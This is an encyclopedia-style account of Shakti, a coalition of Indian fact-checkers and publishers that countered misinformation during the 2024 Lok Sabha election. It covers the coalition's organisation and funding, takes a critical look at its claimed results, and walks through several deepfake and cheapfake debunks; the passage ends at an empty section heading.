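# Shakti: the India Election Fact-Checking Collective of 2024

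## Who formed Shakti, and why

Shakti: India Election Fact-Checking Collective (*shakti* means "power") was a coalition of about fifty Indian fact-checking organisations and news publishers that worked together from March 2024 until that year's Lok Sabha election ended in June. The fact-checkers published articles that each tested one circulating claim and gave a verdict with the evidence. They put these fact-checks into a shared online repository, and publishers around the country translated and republished them.

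Voting for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024, and the results came on 4 June. The day before the count, the Election Commission announced that 642 million people had voted, out of 968 million on the rolls, as Rajesh and Dayal (2024) reported for Reuters. The commission's *Atlas 2024* (2025) gives slightly higher totals, about 646.4 million voters and nearly 980 million registered. Because voting was spread over six weeks, campaigning and rumours continued while people in some places were already at the polls.

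India also had more than 800 million internet users, over half its population. Syed Nazakat, the founder of DataLEADS, the company that coordinated Shakti, gave the number as 820 million in an interview with Enock Nyariki for the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation. His article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India's National Elections* (2024), gives 870 million.

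Shakti set out to fill a language gap. Nazakat told Nyariki that most Indian fact-checkers published in one or two languages, usually Hindi or English, while false claims spread in many more. The big regional-language publishers had the readers but often no team to monitor what was spreading online. Smaller fact-checkers with the necessary skills could not afford to work in more than a few languages.

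That account doesn't quite fit two of Shakti's founders. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at Poynter, certifies fact-checkers against a code of principles. Its assessment *Vishvas.News (MMI Online Limited)* describes a team that publishes in English, Hindi and ten other Indian languages, and Newschecker told the IFCN in 2022 that it worked in more than nine. Even in twelve languages, a specialist website still lacked the audience of an established regional daily.

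### Deepfakes, voice clones and cheapfakes

Google and DataLEADS both presented Shakti as a defence against misinformation "including deepfakes", a term people used loosely in 2024. A deepfake is misleading video or audio, made or altered with AI, in which a real person seems to say or do something they did not. During the campaign, for example, videos circulated in which the Bollywood stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to campaign for a political party. Both men filed police complaints, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024), an analysis written with DataLEADS.

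A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person. Often the maker takes real footage, such as a candidate speaking at a rally, and dubs it with new words in a clone of the candidate's voice.

A cheapfake can be made without advanced AI, by cutting a clip, putting a false label on an old photograph or changing a soundtrack. One video showed the Congress party leader Rahul Gandhi apparently enjoying a sexually explicit song during his walk across India, but somebody had doctored the audio. The example comes from *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024), a pre-election survey of the problem by the Reuters Institute, the journalism research centre at Oxford.

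A voice clone that deceives people is a deepfake by the definition above. But the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a team that tested suspect clips for Indian fact-checkers, listed deepfakes separately from videos with synthetic audio tracks when it described the election for the World Economic Forum (2024). It also uses "cheapfake" for crude edits with an AI voice track. So any count of election deepfakes depends on how the counter defines the term.

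### The fear in early 2024

The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report for 2024 had already put misinformation and disinformation at the top of its list of risks and ranked India first among the countries facing them, according to the Reuters Institute. The ranking covered false information of every kind, and the more specific worry about AI came from other sources.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and IT, said at the start of 2024 that India had "woken up earlier" to deepfakes than other countries because so many of its people were online. He warned social media companies that they would be held responsible for deepfakes on their platforms. Voice clones had already appeared in the 2023 state election in Madhya Pradesh. Karen Rebelo, a journalist at the fact-checker BOOM, was the first to report on them, according to the Reuters Institute's profile *Karen Rebelo*.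 Political parties were also using the technology to make speeches in several languages, personalised video messages and lifelike videos of dead leaders. These leaders included M. Karunanidhi and J. Jayalalithaa, both former chief ministers of Tamil Nadu, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy.

Tamil Nadu had also seen the opposite problem. In 2023 K. Annamalai, a politician from India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), released two audio clips in which P. Thiagarajan, a minister in the state government, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan said the clips were made with AI. The news site Rest of World asked three independent deepfake experts to examine them, and they concluded that the first might have been tampered with and the second was authentic. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when public awareness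 of fakes lets them dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

Not everyone thought AI deserved so much attention. Prateek Waghre, head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, told the Reuters Institute that whether to treat deepfakes as a separate category mattered less than the lack of any lasting remedy for people harmed by fakes of all kinds. The political scientist Gilles Verniers pointed out that social scientists were not yet measuring how deepfakes affected the campaign. In March 2024, the case for expecting a flood of deepfakes rested on a handful of incidents and much extrapolation, but that was probably enough for people who had to plan before the first phase of voting.

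### Google's announcement

Google announced its support for Shakti on 1 March 2024, seven weeks before polling began, and the Indian news agency IANS reported it that afternoon in *Lok Sabha polls* (2024). According to Google's post, *Partnering with news publishers and fact checkers to tackle misinformation*, the project would connect independent fact-checkers with Indian-language publishers from that day until the end of the election, so that they could share fact-checks, research and alerts about viral falsehoods. It would also train journalists to verify information, detect deepfakes and use Google's tools, such as Fact Check Explorer, a search engine for fact-checks.

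The training met a need. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS had told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms were not ready for deepfakes and that many journalists still lacked the basic skills to debunk a simple fake, let alone an AI-made one.

In February, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied in part that some experts had characterised his policies that way. Chandrasekhar publicly accused Google of breaking India's IT rules. Then, on the day Shakti was announced, his ministry issued an advisory asking online platforms to label synthetic content and remove unlawful deepfakes. The advisory, which the ministry revised two weeks later, had no statutory force, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. On 12 March, in *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024), Google listed Shakti among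 its measures for the election, alongside identity checks for political advertisers and new limits on the election questions Gemini would answer. Google drew no link between the Gemini dispute and its support for Shakti, and a project with this many partners was probably in preparation before the dispute began.

In February and March 2024, the digital rights group Access Now (2024) tested YouTube, which Google owns, by submitting 48 advertisements containing election falsehoods, including one with the claim that the votes of people over 50 would count double. YouTube approved all 48. Access Now had scheduled them for a distant date so that they would not go live by accident. Reviewing advertisements is a different job from funding fact-checkers, but Google was funding fact-checkers while YouTube was failing to catch election falsehoods in advertisements.

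### Who did what

According to Google's announcement, DataLEADS would lead the project in collaboration with the Misinformation Combat Alliance (MCA) and five fact-checking outfits, The Quint, Vishvas News, BOOM, Factly and Newschecker. The Google News Initiative (GNI), which funds and trains news organisations, would support it. CeRAI, an artificial intelligence centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that lists a seat on Shakti's advisory council, describes the same roles in *Advisory Activities*. Some accounts are less precise. In *Fact-Checking Election Misinformation & the 'Shakti' of Collaboration* (2024), Abhilash Mallick, who edits The Quint's fact-checks, credited GNI with launching Shakti and didn't mention DataLEADS.

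DataLEADS, Shakti's coordinator, is a media and technology company based in New Delhi. It runs First Check, an IFCN-certified health fact-checking project. It had also worked for years with Google, Shakti's funder. DataLEADS's *Our Approach* lists the GNI India Training Network, which trains journalists to deal with misinformation, and FactShala, a media-literacy programme that GNI supports. Shakti therefore began with a pool of journalists whom the two companies' earlier programmes had trained.

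The MCA was a partner in Shakti and did not lead it, though their overlapping membership makes the mistake easy to understand. Ten organisations from fact-checking, media, technology and public relations launched the alliance in March 2022, with Bharat Gupta, the chief executive of Jagran New Media, as its first president, the Press Trust of India reported (PTI, 2022). By late 2023 its members included twelve fact-checking organisations, according to a list in The Quint, and all five of Shakti's founding fact-checkers were among them. Google's list of collaborators names both the alliance and those five members.

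The five were of rather different kinds:

- **BOOM** has checked facts since 2016. It publishes in English, Hindi and Bengali, and in 2018 it became the first Indian newsroom in Facebook's third-party fact-checking programme, according to BOOM's *About Us*.
- **The Quint** is a digital news publisher. Its fact-checking unit, WebQoof, dates from May 2017 and concentrates on politics and health, with a staff of six or seven, according to the IFCN's assessment *The Quint*.
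- **Vishvas News** came out of the Dainik Jagran newspaper group, as Nazakat and Malik (2019) describe, and it has its own fact-checking team.
- **Factly** is a fact-checking organisation under the chief executive Rakesh Dubbudu. It belongs to the MCA and lists Shakti among its partnerships.
- **Newschecker** belongs to a company called NC Media Networks, which in 2022 had 22 people working on it full time.

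In Google's announcement, Ritu Kapur, The Quint's co-founder, called for the group to do "prebunking" as well as check claims that had already gone viral. Prebunking means warning people about a falsehood before they encounter it.

### The publishers and the money

Google invited other publishers to sign up, and gave priority to those producing original news in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Bengali or Marathi. Nazakat told Nyariki that the organisers chose the fifty or so newsrooms for their spread of regions and languages, and that between them the members could handle almost twenty languages and publish in more than ten. He also thought that a newspaper in southern India would understand the politics there better than someone in New Delhi.

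PTI and India Today both joined, and India Today's parent group already had a fact-checking team working in four languages. The best-known regional publisher to join was Malayala Manorama, a 136-year-old newspaper with millions of readers. MediaNews4U reported at the time that its digital edition, Manorama Online, had its own fact-checking desk and WhatsApp helpline. Some of the publishers were therefore also fact-checkers. Shakti appealed to publishers without such a desk because they could run fact-checks without employing fact-checkers. Nazakat recalled that one senior editor nonetheless doubted that publishers would see any reason to take part.

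Accounts of the coalition's size vary, mostly because it grew. Nazakat spoke of about fifty newsrooms. GIJN's *Innovative Strategies to Fight Electoral Disinformation Campaigns*, a report from a conference panel that included DataLEADS, gives "100-plus" members for the 2024 general election. That figure seems to date from after the election. In *Empowering India's news ecosystem*, Durga Raghunath (2024), Google's head of Indian news partnerships, counted over 50 publishers during the election and 100 only after Shakti had moved on to state elections.

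Google put no figure on its support when it announced Shakti, and none appears in its 12 March statement, Raghunath's review of the year or Nazakat's two accounts. The USD 13.2 million mentioned in the announcement is for the Global Fact Check Fund, a separate scheme that Google and YouTube set up for fact-checking organisations around the world. Inc42's *Google Announces $1 Mn Google.org Grant To Promote News Literacy In India* reported an earlier grant from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, but that USD 1 million went to the media-development organisation Internews for a separate news-literacy project with DataLEADS as a partner. Without a figure for Shakti, outsiders cannot work out what each fact-check cost, which editors planning something similar elsewhere would surely want to know.

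### The Meedan coalition

Shakti is easy to confuse with another alliance from the same election. Meedan, a technology non-profit, makes Check, software that runs WhatsApp tiplines. The public can forward suspicious messages to these numbers. In *Fighting misinformation during the 2024 Indian elections*, Meedan announced that The Quint, BOOM, Factly and Newschecker would share their tipline data, so that each could see, in anonymised form, what the others' audiences were asking about. India had about 400 million WhatsApp users, and outsiders cannot search private chats, so those requests were among the few early signs that a rumour was spreading.

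Four of Shakti's five founding fact-checkers also belonged to Meedan's election project. Meedan named neither DataLEADS nor Google as a partner, and it also supported Ekta, an older fact-checking consortium that included Factly. Meedan's partners pooled questions from the public, while Shakti's members pooled finished articles for readers. A forwarded message that reached BOOM through Meedan's project could therefore become a Malayalam news story through Shakti.

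## How a fact-check reached fifty newsrooms

Nazakat told Nyariki that regional newsrooms alerted DataLEADS to claims going viral in their area, and DataLEADS passed the claims to the fact-checkers. DataLEADS also had people watching social media. In NDTV's *Learnings From A Collaborative Effort To Protect Democracy From Misinformation*, Nazakat wrote that they kept an online record of risks in all 28 Indian states and sent newsrooms a daily alert about viral falsehoods and deepfakes.

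A fact-checker then investigated the claim, wrote up the verdict and uploaded the article to the repository. DataLEADS asked the fact-checkers to focus on a few key areas and to upload their work every day. They were already doing much of this work. The Quint, for example, contributed fact-checks from its existing unit, WebQoof.

About 60 stories a day arrived in the repository, and DataLEADS gave each one what Nazakat called a "hygiene check" before publishers could use it. He didn't say what the check covered. It was probably an editorial review of the finished article, since investigating every claim again would have needed a far larger staff.

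Each publisher assigned a couple of people to open the repository, translate what suited their readers and publish it. They did no investigating of their own. On 6 April, for example, the broadcaster NDTV ran a BOOM fact-check of a video showing two guests fighting in a television studio. People were sharing it as footage of Congress and BJP panellists in Manipur, but the clip was old and came from an Afghan channel. NDTV's listing credits BOOM but doesn't name Shakti, so the broadcaster may have got the story another way.

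This saved publishers hours, but it also removed a safeguard, since an editor who rechecks a story can catch the original fact-checker's mistake. A mistake that got past Shakti's hygiene check could have appeared in a dozen languages the same day. Nazakat knew the risk, and told Nyariki that a story could reach millions of people within minutes of a publisher picking it up. He did not describe a procedure for correcting the translations if the original was wrong.

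### Keeping rivals together

Every partner had a two-page memorandum of understanding that set out its role. DataLEADS also held daily meetings, and Nazakat thought this openness built trust. He had appealed to editors to put competition aside for the election, but he thought it mattered just as much that he asked little of their newsrooms, which were already short of people because reporters were out covering the campaign.

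Nazakat said the republished stories did well for publishers on social media and reached readers who would never have visited the fact-checkers' websites. He reported no legal problems or disputes between members.

Older relationships probably helped too. In a tenth-anniversary book by DataLEADS (2026), Eoghan Sweeney, who trained journalists on one of the organisation's first courses, recalls being warned that Indian newsrooms felt "outright hostility" towards one another and would never cooperate. Another contributor, Pratyush Ranjan, attended the first course in 2018, became a trainer and now runs fact-checking at the Press Trust of India (PTI). Jayant Mammen Mathew, the executive editor of Malayala Manorama, writes that Nazakat is a former colleague. The book is a collection of tributes, so its praise is weak evidence, but it shows that some of the people who had to trust one another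 in 2024 had known one another for years.

Nazakat's main example of the system is PTI, which publishes fact-checks in two languages. Other members of Shakti republished them in eleven more. Kaur assessed PTI's fact-checking unit for the IFCN in *Press Trust of India*, when the unit was little more than a year old. At the time, the unit hoped to debunk false information in smaller cities, and translation into eleven more languages served that aim well.

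PTI is also a favourable case. It is a news agency that supplies copy to other publishers, so they would have published some of its fact-checks without Shakti. A small fact-checking website with no subscribers would be a better test of what the coalition added.

### The claimed results

All the headline figures come from DataLEADS, which ran Shakti, or from Google, which paid for it.

| Claimed result | Where it appears |
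|---|---|
| More than 6,600 fact-checks in three months | Nyariki, NDTV, Raghunath |
| More than 300 people taking part | Nyariki, NDTV, Raghunath |
| 67 new fact-checking desks | Nyariki, NDTV, Raghunath |
| 92% more fact-checks | NDTV, Raghunath |
| 180% more fact-checks in regional languages | NDTV, Raghunath |
| Rises of 302% in Kannada, 282% in Marathi and 236% in Tamil | NDTV |
| Publication 78% faster | Raghunath |

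The press repeated some of these numbers without testing them. For example, *How Google News fought misinformation in India in 2024* (2024), a news-agency story in The Morung Express, reproduces Raghunath's figures and attributes them to her.

### What the 6,600 can mean

Nazakat told Nyariki that Shakti "produced" over 6,600 fact-checks. In his own article he wrote that the coalition "distributed and amplified" them, and Raghunath also used "amplified". Mallick of The Quint wrote of publishers "distributing and amplifying" more than 6,000. The difference matters because fifty publishers that each republished one or two fact-checks a day would pass 6,600 in three months, even if the fact-checkers had investigated only a few hundred claims.

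Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, counted 258 election fact-checks that BOOM had published in English, Hindi and Bengali between 1 March and 31 May. Shakti's total was about 26 times that number. Other fact-checkers had similar output to BOOM's. The Quint contributed just over 300, and Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 pieces of election misinformation in a slightly longer period, from 1 February to 4 June.

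India had 17 IFCN-certified fact-checking organisations at the time, according to Nazakat's article for GIJN. If all 17 had joined Shakti and published as many election fact-checks as BOOM, they would have produced about 4,400 together.

The total may also include stories unrelated to the election, which would close some of the gap. In May, 101 of BOOM's 128 fact-checks concerned the election, so about a fifth did not. Over the whole of 2024, BOOM published 1,291 fact-checks on all subjects, about 320 a quarter. Seventeen organisations working at that rate would publish about 5,500 in a quarter, still short of 6,600 even on a very generous assumption about the membership.

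Translations are the likelier explanation. Nazakat said that about 60% of the fact-checks were in regional languages, while most fact-checkers published only in Hindi or English. If the 60% applies to the 6,600, about 4,000 were in regional languages and about 2,600 in Hindi or English. The 2,600 is ten times BOOM's output, which a coalition of this size could plausibly manage. BOOM excludes translations from its annual total, so comparing the two organisations exaggerates Shakti's output if Shakti counted them.

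The figure of 60 stories a day is harder to reconcile, because at that rate the repository would have taken in about 5,500 items over three months, before any publisher translated them. But Vishvas News and Newschecker both publish in many languages and may have uploaded each version separately.

The 6,600 is therefore best read as a count of published or shared items, with a Kannada version counted separately from its English original. The number of distinct false claims must be much lower, because several fact-checkers often check the same viral clip. Nazakat offered the 60% as evidence that misinformation had spread well beyond Hindi and English. If most of those stories were translations, the figure mainly reflects how much translation was done.

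### The percentages

Neither Nazakat nor Raghunath said which earlier period the increases were measured against. Nazakat described the 92% as a rise in all published fact-checks, while Raghunath described it as a rise in election-related ones. Fact-checkers write more about elections during one, so a comparison with the previous winter would have shown a large increase even without Shakti.

The coalition was also adding members. MediaNews4U reported Manorama Online's arrival on 18 April, the day before voting began, in *Manorama Online and Project Shakti fight deepfakes in 2024 Elections* (2024). Each new publisher would have raised the totals.

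The 180% is an average across what Nazakat called the "top 8" regional languages. He didn't explain how he chose them, and leaving out languages with smaller increases would raise the average. If it is a simple average, fact-checks in the five languages he didn't name rose by about 124% on average, well below the increases in Kannada, Marathi and Tamil. The Kannada figure means the number of fact-checks roughly quadrupled. That could be from 20 to 80 or from 500 to 2,000, and only the second increase would have made much difference to people who read the news in Kannada.

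The size of the increase in regional-language fact-checks is in doubt, but an increase is believable because Shakti recruited regional publishers and gave them stories to translate.

The figure of "78% faster" publication most likely compares translating a finished fact-check with doing one from scratch. Nazakat wrote that newsrooms could immediately republish fact-checks that had taken a few hours to produce. A saving of 78% would cut a four-hour job to about fifty minutes, which seems reasonable for translating and editing an article. If so, the fact-checkers worked no faster, and a false claim had just as long to spread before the first fact-check appeared.

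### People, desks and readers

Nazakat wrote for GIJN that more than 260 fact-checkers, reporters and editors took part. His NDTV article gave more than 300, but that number included technologists, which may explain some of the difference.

Nazakat told Nyariki that 67 news organisations had set up "pop-up" fact-checking units, yet he put the coalition at about fifty newsrooms. Some media groups may have opened a desk for each language, or more newsrooms may have joined later. Shakti asked publishers for only a couple of people, so a desk could be very small. The term "pop-up" suggests that many were temporary, though Raghunath called them simply "new fact-checking desks". Neither she nor Nazakat said how many outlasted the election.

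Nazakat also made much larger claims. He wrote that the work helped protect millions of voters from misinformation and played an important role in "saving the integrity of elections". He told Nyariki that audiences trust the media more when it helps them work out what is true. His three accounts include no reader survey, and neither they nor Raghunath's review give page views for the fact-checks. Even good readership figures would not show whether anyone changed their mind, or whether the people who saw a correction were those who had believed the rumour.

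In August 2024 Nazakat said that DataLEADS was reviewing the project, gathering impact assessments and interviewing participants individually. Journalists can say whether the repository saved them time, but finding out what readers believed would have required asking them, ideally by comparing people who had seen a fact-check with similar people who hadn't.

### Shakti after the election

Google had announced a project that would last until the general election ended. By August, Nazakat wanted to make it permanent. He told Nyariki that Shakti could take on false claims about money, health and climate change, and that a "Shakti Global" might work across borders. He said Google was committed to supporting it.

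Shakti continued after the election. In December 2024 Raghunath reported that more than 1,700 journalists had received specialised training and that the coalition, which by then had 100 publishers, had taken on new topics and was covering state elections in Maharashtra, Jharkhand and Delhi. The state elections involved less work than the national one. BOOM published 40 fact-checks on the state elections of late 2024, compared with 307 on the national election.

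The few available sources do not establish how active Shakti was in 2025 or 2026, or whether it had closed. The timeline in DataLEADS's anniversary book lists Shakti's launch in March 2024, but its 2025 entries are an academy with an AI training programme and a new company in Singapore. The timeline mostly records launches and awards, so a continuing project would not appear in it. In the same book, the media educator Kanchan Kaur includes Shakti in a description of what DataLEADS does "today". The DataLEADS website also shows Shakti's logo among its platforms.

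A coalition of this kind can return after a quiet spell. Ekta, the older Indian consortium, first came together for a state election in Rajasthan in late 2018 and regrouped in 2021, according to Meedan's *Launching Ekta, a new fact-checking consortium for India*.

### Less money for fact-checkers

Any revival would depend on fact-checkers being able to fund the original investigations, and many lost funding after 2024. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. It kept the programme elsewhere, but fact-checkers in other countries now had reason to worry about losing a major source of income.

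The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members worldwide in February 2026, and 141 organisations replied. According to its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, 45.3% of them had lost revenue during 2025, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. On average, Meta's share of their revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3% in a year, and TikTok's from 11.9% to 5.1%. The survey gives no separate results for India.

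*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count of fact-checkers, found that ten projects started in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. One that stopped was Logically Facts, which had lost its income from Meta and TikTok. About 437 projects were still active worldwide in June 2026, including about two dozen in India.

Google, which funded Shakti, also made cuts. The British charity Full Fact received more than £1 million from Google or Google-backed funds in 2024, over a third of its income. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* that Full Fact had since lost all of this funding and cut about a quarter of its staff. This shows how quickly a fact-checker can lose such support, though it doesn't reveal Google's plans for India.

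Shakti left the cost of verification with the fact-checkers rather than the publishers. If the fact-checkers have to cut staff, the repository will have fewer stories, even if many newsrooms are willing to translate them. Translation may be getting cheaper, as 55.5% of the organisations in the IFCN survey were using AI for it, though 36.5% complained of poor support for languages other than English. The share of fact-checkers collaborating at least monthly rose from 35.3% in 2024 to 58.4% in 2025, while the share working with media outlets, as Shakti's fact-checkers had done, fell from 70.9% to 65.7%.

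## How suspected deepfakes were tested, and the main debunks

Most of the fact-checks in Shakti's repository needed no special equipment. Suspected voice clones were harder to check because journalists wanted detection software and someone to interpret its results, and few newsrooms had either.

Shakti set up a Synthetic Media and Deepfakes Advisory Council. One member was Mayank Vatsa, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, whose department built Itisaar, a deepfake detector that BOOM used repeatedly during the campaign. The human rights group WITNESS also belonged to Shakti. Nazakat wrote in his NDTV article that the organisers surveyed Indian fact-checkers and then held detection workshops with WITNESS and Indian AI scientists. The workshops covered manual verification and "glitch analysis", which presumably meant searching a clip for flaws left by AI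 tools.

Nazakat didn't describe a set procedure for getting a clip to the council. Judging by the published fact-checks, reporters contacted the experts themselves.

### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) had a set procedure for testing suspected deepfakes. It was part of the Misinformation Combat Alliance, separate from Shakti, and had a different backer, Meta. But the DAU lists all five of Shakti's founding fact-checkers as partners, and they could use both projects.

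In *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024), Meta promised a tipline in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Pamposh Raina, head of the unit that ran it, says in *Year of elections* that it opened in March 2024, less than a month before voting began. Anyone who doubted an audio or video clip could forward it on WhatsApp. Staff reviewed the clip and, if they suspected any part of it was AI-made, ran several detection tools. If at least three tools indicated AI manipulation, the unit sent the clip to outside forensic and detection specialists. After they replied, the unit published a report on its website and sent a copy to whoever had forwarded the clip.

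Raina wrote that the unit's mandate was "to verify and not fact-check". The unit established whether a clip was synthetic, and its twelve partner organisations checked the claim people were making with it. The unit also reported misuse to ElevenLabs, a voice-generation software company, which banned a series of users as a result.

The three-tool rule protects against a single faulty detector, but less so against several with the same weakness, for instance because they were trained on similar recordings. Raina didn't say how many tools the unit ran on each clip, which matters because three positive results out of three would be much better evidence than three out of eight. The rule could also let a fake through, because if loud music kept most of the tools from detecting it, the clip would never go to the specialists who might have recognised it.

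### The Aamir Khan video

A week before voting began, a 28-second video was circulating in which the actor Aamir Khan appeared to campaign for Congress, the main opposition party. The Chandigarh branch of the party's youth wing posted it on Facebook on 12 April. Newschecker's Tanujit Das explained how he tested it in *Viral Video Of Aamir Khan Endorsing Congress Is Manipulated Using AI* (2024).

Das first noticed that Khan's lips and expressions didn't match the words. Nine seconds in, a glowing red graphic like those used by the Star television network appeared at the bottom of the picture. Khan had once presented a talk show on Star Plus called *Satyamev Jayate*, so Das searched YouTube for its trailers. He found the same footage in a promo from 30 August 2016 on the programme's official channel.

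In the promo, Khan tells viewers that the bad news is that he will talk to them again on Sunday, and the good news is that he will do so for only five Sundays. Whoever made the fake kept the joke's structure but replaced the bad news with the BJP's promises and the five Sundays with the five guarantees in the Congress party's manifesto.

The DAU then ran the clip through several detectors, which all indicated AI manipulation. Hive flagged Khan's speech in the second part of the video, and TrueMedia also found signs of AI editing. Das reported that a third tool, Loccus, found only 36.07% of the audio to be authentic. Many detectors give the probability that a recording is genuine, rather than the share that is genuine. If Loccus did so here, its result meant there was a better than one-in-three chance that Khan had said it.

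The 2016 promo made that uncertainty unimportant. An official source released it more than seven years before the election, and it has the same pictures with different words. Any reader can play the two videos side by side. Readers cannot inspect the model behind a detector's score, and a detector can mistake real material for fake, or fake for real. Even a correct score would not have revealed what Khan originally said.

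The detectors still helped establish how someone had made the fake. The promo would have exposed the new soundtrack as fake even if a human mimic had recorded it, so it couldn't show whether AI was involved. Anyone counting AI fakes therefore has to rely partly on detector results, which are weaker evidence.

### Ranveer Singh and Rahul Gandhi

BOOM debunked a similar video of the actor Ranveer Singh on 18 April. In the 42-second clip, which a Congress spokesperson had posted on X, Singh seemed to say that Modi wanted to celebrate Indians' "sad lives", their fear and their unemployment. BOOM's Srijit Das (2024), in *Video Of Ranveer Singh Criticising PM Modi Is A Deepfake*, traced the visuals to an interview that the news agency ANI had posted four days earlier. In it, Singh, who was visiting the holy city of Varanasi, praised Modi for celebrating India's heritage.

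Itisaar flagged the voice as a clone. Contrails AI, a company that develops detectors, reached the same conclusion about the sound but told BOOM that the "frames appear to be entirely real". NDTV republished the story and credited both BOOM and the Shakti Collective.

BOOM had found the same technique in a video of Rahul Gandhi appearing to resign from Congress. In the fake audio, he said in Hindi that he was tired of being a Hindu for the sake of elections and was going to his grandfather's house in Italy. *AI Voice Clone Video Of Rahul Gandhi's Resignation Viral Online* (Hazel Gandhi, 2024) described how a reverse image search on frames from the video led to footage from 3 April of Gandhi filing his nomination papers in Wayanad, Kerala, where he had read the candidate's oath in English. Itisaar again rated the audio as fake. ThePrint republished the story as *Rahul Gandhi didn't resign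 from Congress, social media video has AI-generated audio*, with a credit to Shakti.

The Quint investigated the resignation video separately and got very different scores from two detectors. In *Manipulated Video Shared to Claim Rahul Gandhi Resigned From Congress*, it reported that AI or Not put the likelihood of AI-generated audio at 58%, while TrueMedia's tool put it at 96%. The first score alone would have given an editor little to go on. The Quint also had the original footage, so it could confidently call the video false while writing only that the audio was "likely" AI-generated.

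### A phone call with no original

The supposed phone call between Swati Maliwal and Dhruv Rathee was harder to test. Maliwal, a member of parliament from the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), had accused an aide to Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, of assaulting her at Kejriwal's home on 13 May. Rathee, a popular YouTuber, published a video questioning her complaint. In the fake call, Maliwal told Rathee that the attack happened in front of Kejriwal and his wife, and the two discussed payments.

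In *Viral Phone Call Between Swati Maliwal And Dhruv Rathee Is A Deepfake*, BOOM's Archis Chowdhury (2024) had no source footage to trace, so he had to begin with the sound. Nine seconds in, he noticed a jump where Maliwal's voice overlapped with itself. Itisaar rated the recording as fake with very high confidence, and researchers at Contrails found "clear patterns of AI voice cloning" in both speakers. NDTV republished this story too as part of Shakti.

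Logically Facts reached the same verdict a day later. Rahul Adhikari (2024), in *'AI-generated, fake'*, pointed out robotic voices and a lack of natural pauses. Vatsa, whom Adhikari identified as a member of Shakti's advisory council, confirmed a positive result from Itisaar. WITNESS used different software, from the company DeepMedia, and also found significant signs of manipulation.

The two outlets' verdicts weren't fully independent, since both used Itisaar and Logically Facts relied on one of the tool's developers to confirm the result. The findings from Contrails and DeepMedia make the case much stronger, but readers still had to trust the experts in a way they didn't for the Khan or Gandhi debunks.

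The debunks also came late. People were sharing the call by 24 May, the day before Delhi voted, but BOOM didn't publish its fact-check until 29 May. Karen Rebelo (2024) reports in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* that one post with the recording had more than 91,600 views and that no Community Notes correction was visible on the X posts that shared it.

### The Owaisi hymn

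In March, people shared a video in which Asaduddin Owaisi, the Muslim MP for Hyderabad, appeared to recite a hymn to the Hindu god Shiva. BOOM found the original speech, in which Owaisi talked about beef exports. It also found similar audio in a 2020 YouTube video of the hymn by Arvind Trivedi, an actor who played the demon king Ravan on television. Itisaar detected AI lip-syncing, in which software alters a speaker's mouth movements to match new audio, and BOOM called the video a deepfake.

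Logically Facts used a different label. In *Edited video shared as Hyderabad MP Asaduddin Owaisi chanting Hindu prayer*, Rajeswari Parasa (2024) described the clip as edited, digitally manipulated and slowed down. The lengths fit that account, since BOOM matched the clip to 20 seconds of the speech and the version Parasa examined lasted 34 seconds. Both outlets may be right, because someone could have slowed the footage and also altered the lips. They agreed that Owaisi had not recited the hymn, but in a count of deepfakes based on headlines, only BOOM's would add the video.

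### The Amit Shah video: a fake, but not a deepfake

In late April a video spread in which Amit Shah, the home minister, seemed to promise to end reservations for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Reservations are quotas, mainly in education and government jobs, for historically disadvantaged groups, and a threat to abolish them could lose a party many votes.

The clip carried the logo of V6 News, a Telugu channel, and BOOM traced it to a speech Shah gave in Telangana in April 2023. Alt News reported that in the original, Shah said a BJP government would abolish "unconstitutional reservation for Muslims" and that the right belonged to the other three groups. Someone had cut the speech so that it seemed to mean nearly the opposite.

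Making the doctored video of Amit Shah took only simple editing tools, according to Logically Facts (2024), but the BJP and several mainstream news organisations called it a deepfake. On 30 April Shah played the original and the doctored version to reporters, which The Week reported under the headline *Amit Shah plays original clip to counter his deep fake video* (2024).

The mistake also got into research data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors news reports of harm from AI, classed the episode as an AI incident in *Jharkhand Congress Account Withheld Over Amit Shah Deepfake Video* (2024), reasoning that a "deepfake" video "implies the use of AI systems". The video was made by cutting up a speech, so researchers who use such a database to measure AI's part in the election could count it by mistake.

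Police arrested several people over the video, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Can deepfakes be good for democracy?*. Delhi police also sent a notice to the head of Congress in Jharkhand state. One of the accused, Arun Reddy, got bail in mid-May, according to news reports in the OECD's *Delhi court grants bail in Amit Shah deepfake video case* (2024).

A group of lawyers asked the Delhi High Court to make the Election Commission ban deepfakes from political communication, but the court declined at the start of May. On 6 May, after two of the seven phases of voting, the commission told parties in an advisory to remove deepfakes within three hours of noticing them. Fact-checkers typically needed a few hours to debunk a claim, so a party would often have had to decide whether to remove a post before any fact-checker had published a verdict.

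### The Dinesh Yadav video: genuine, but dismissed as a deepfake

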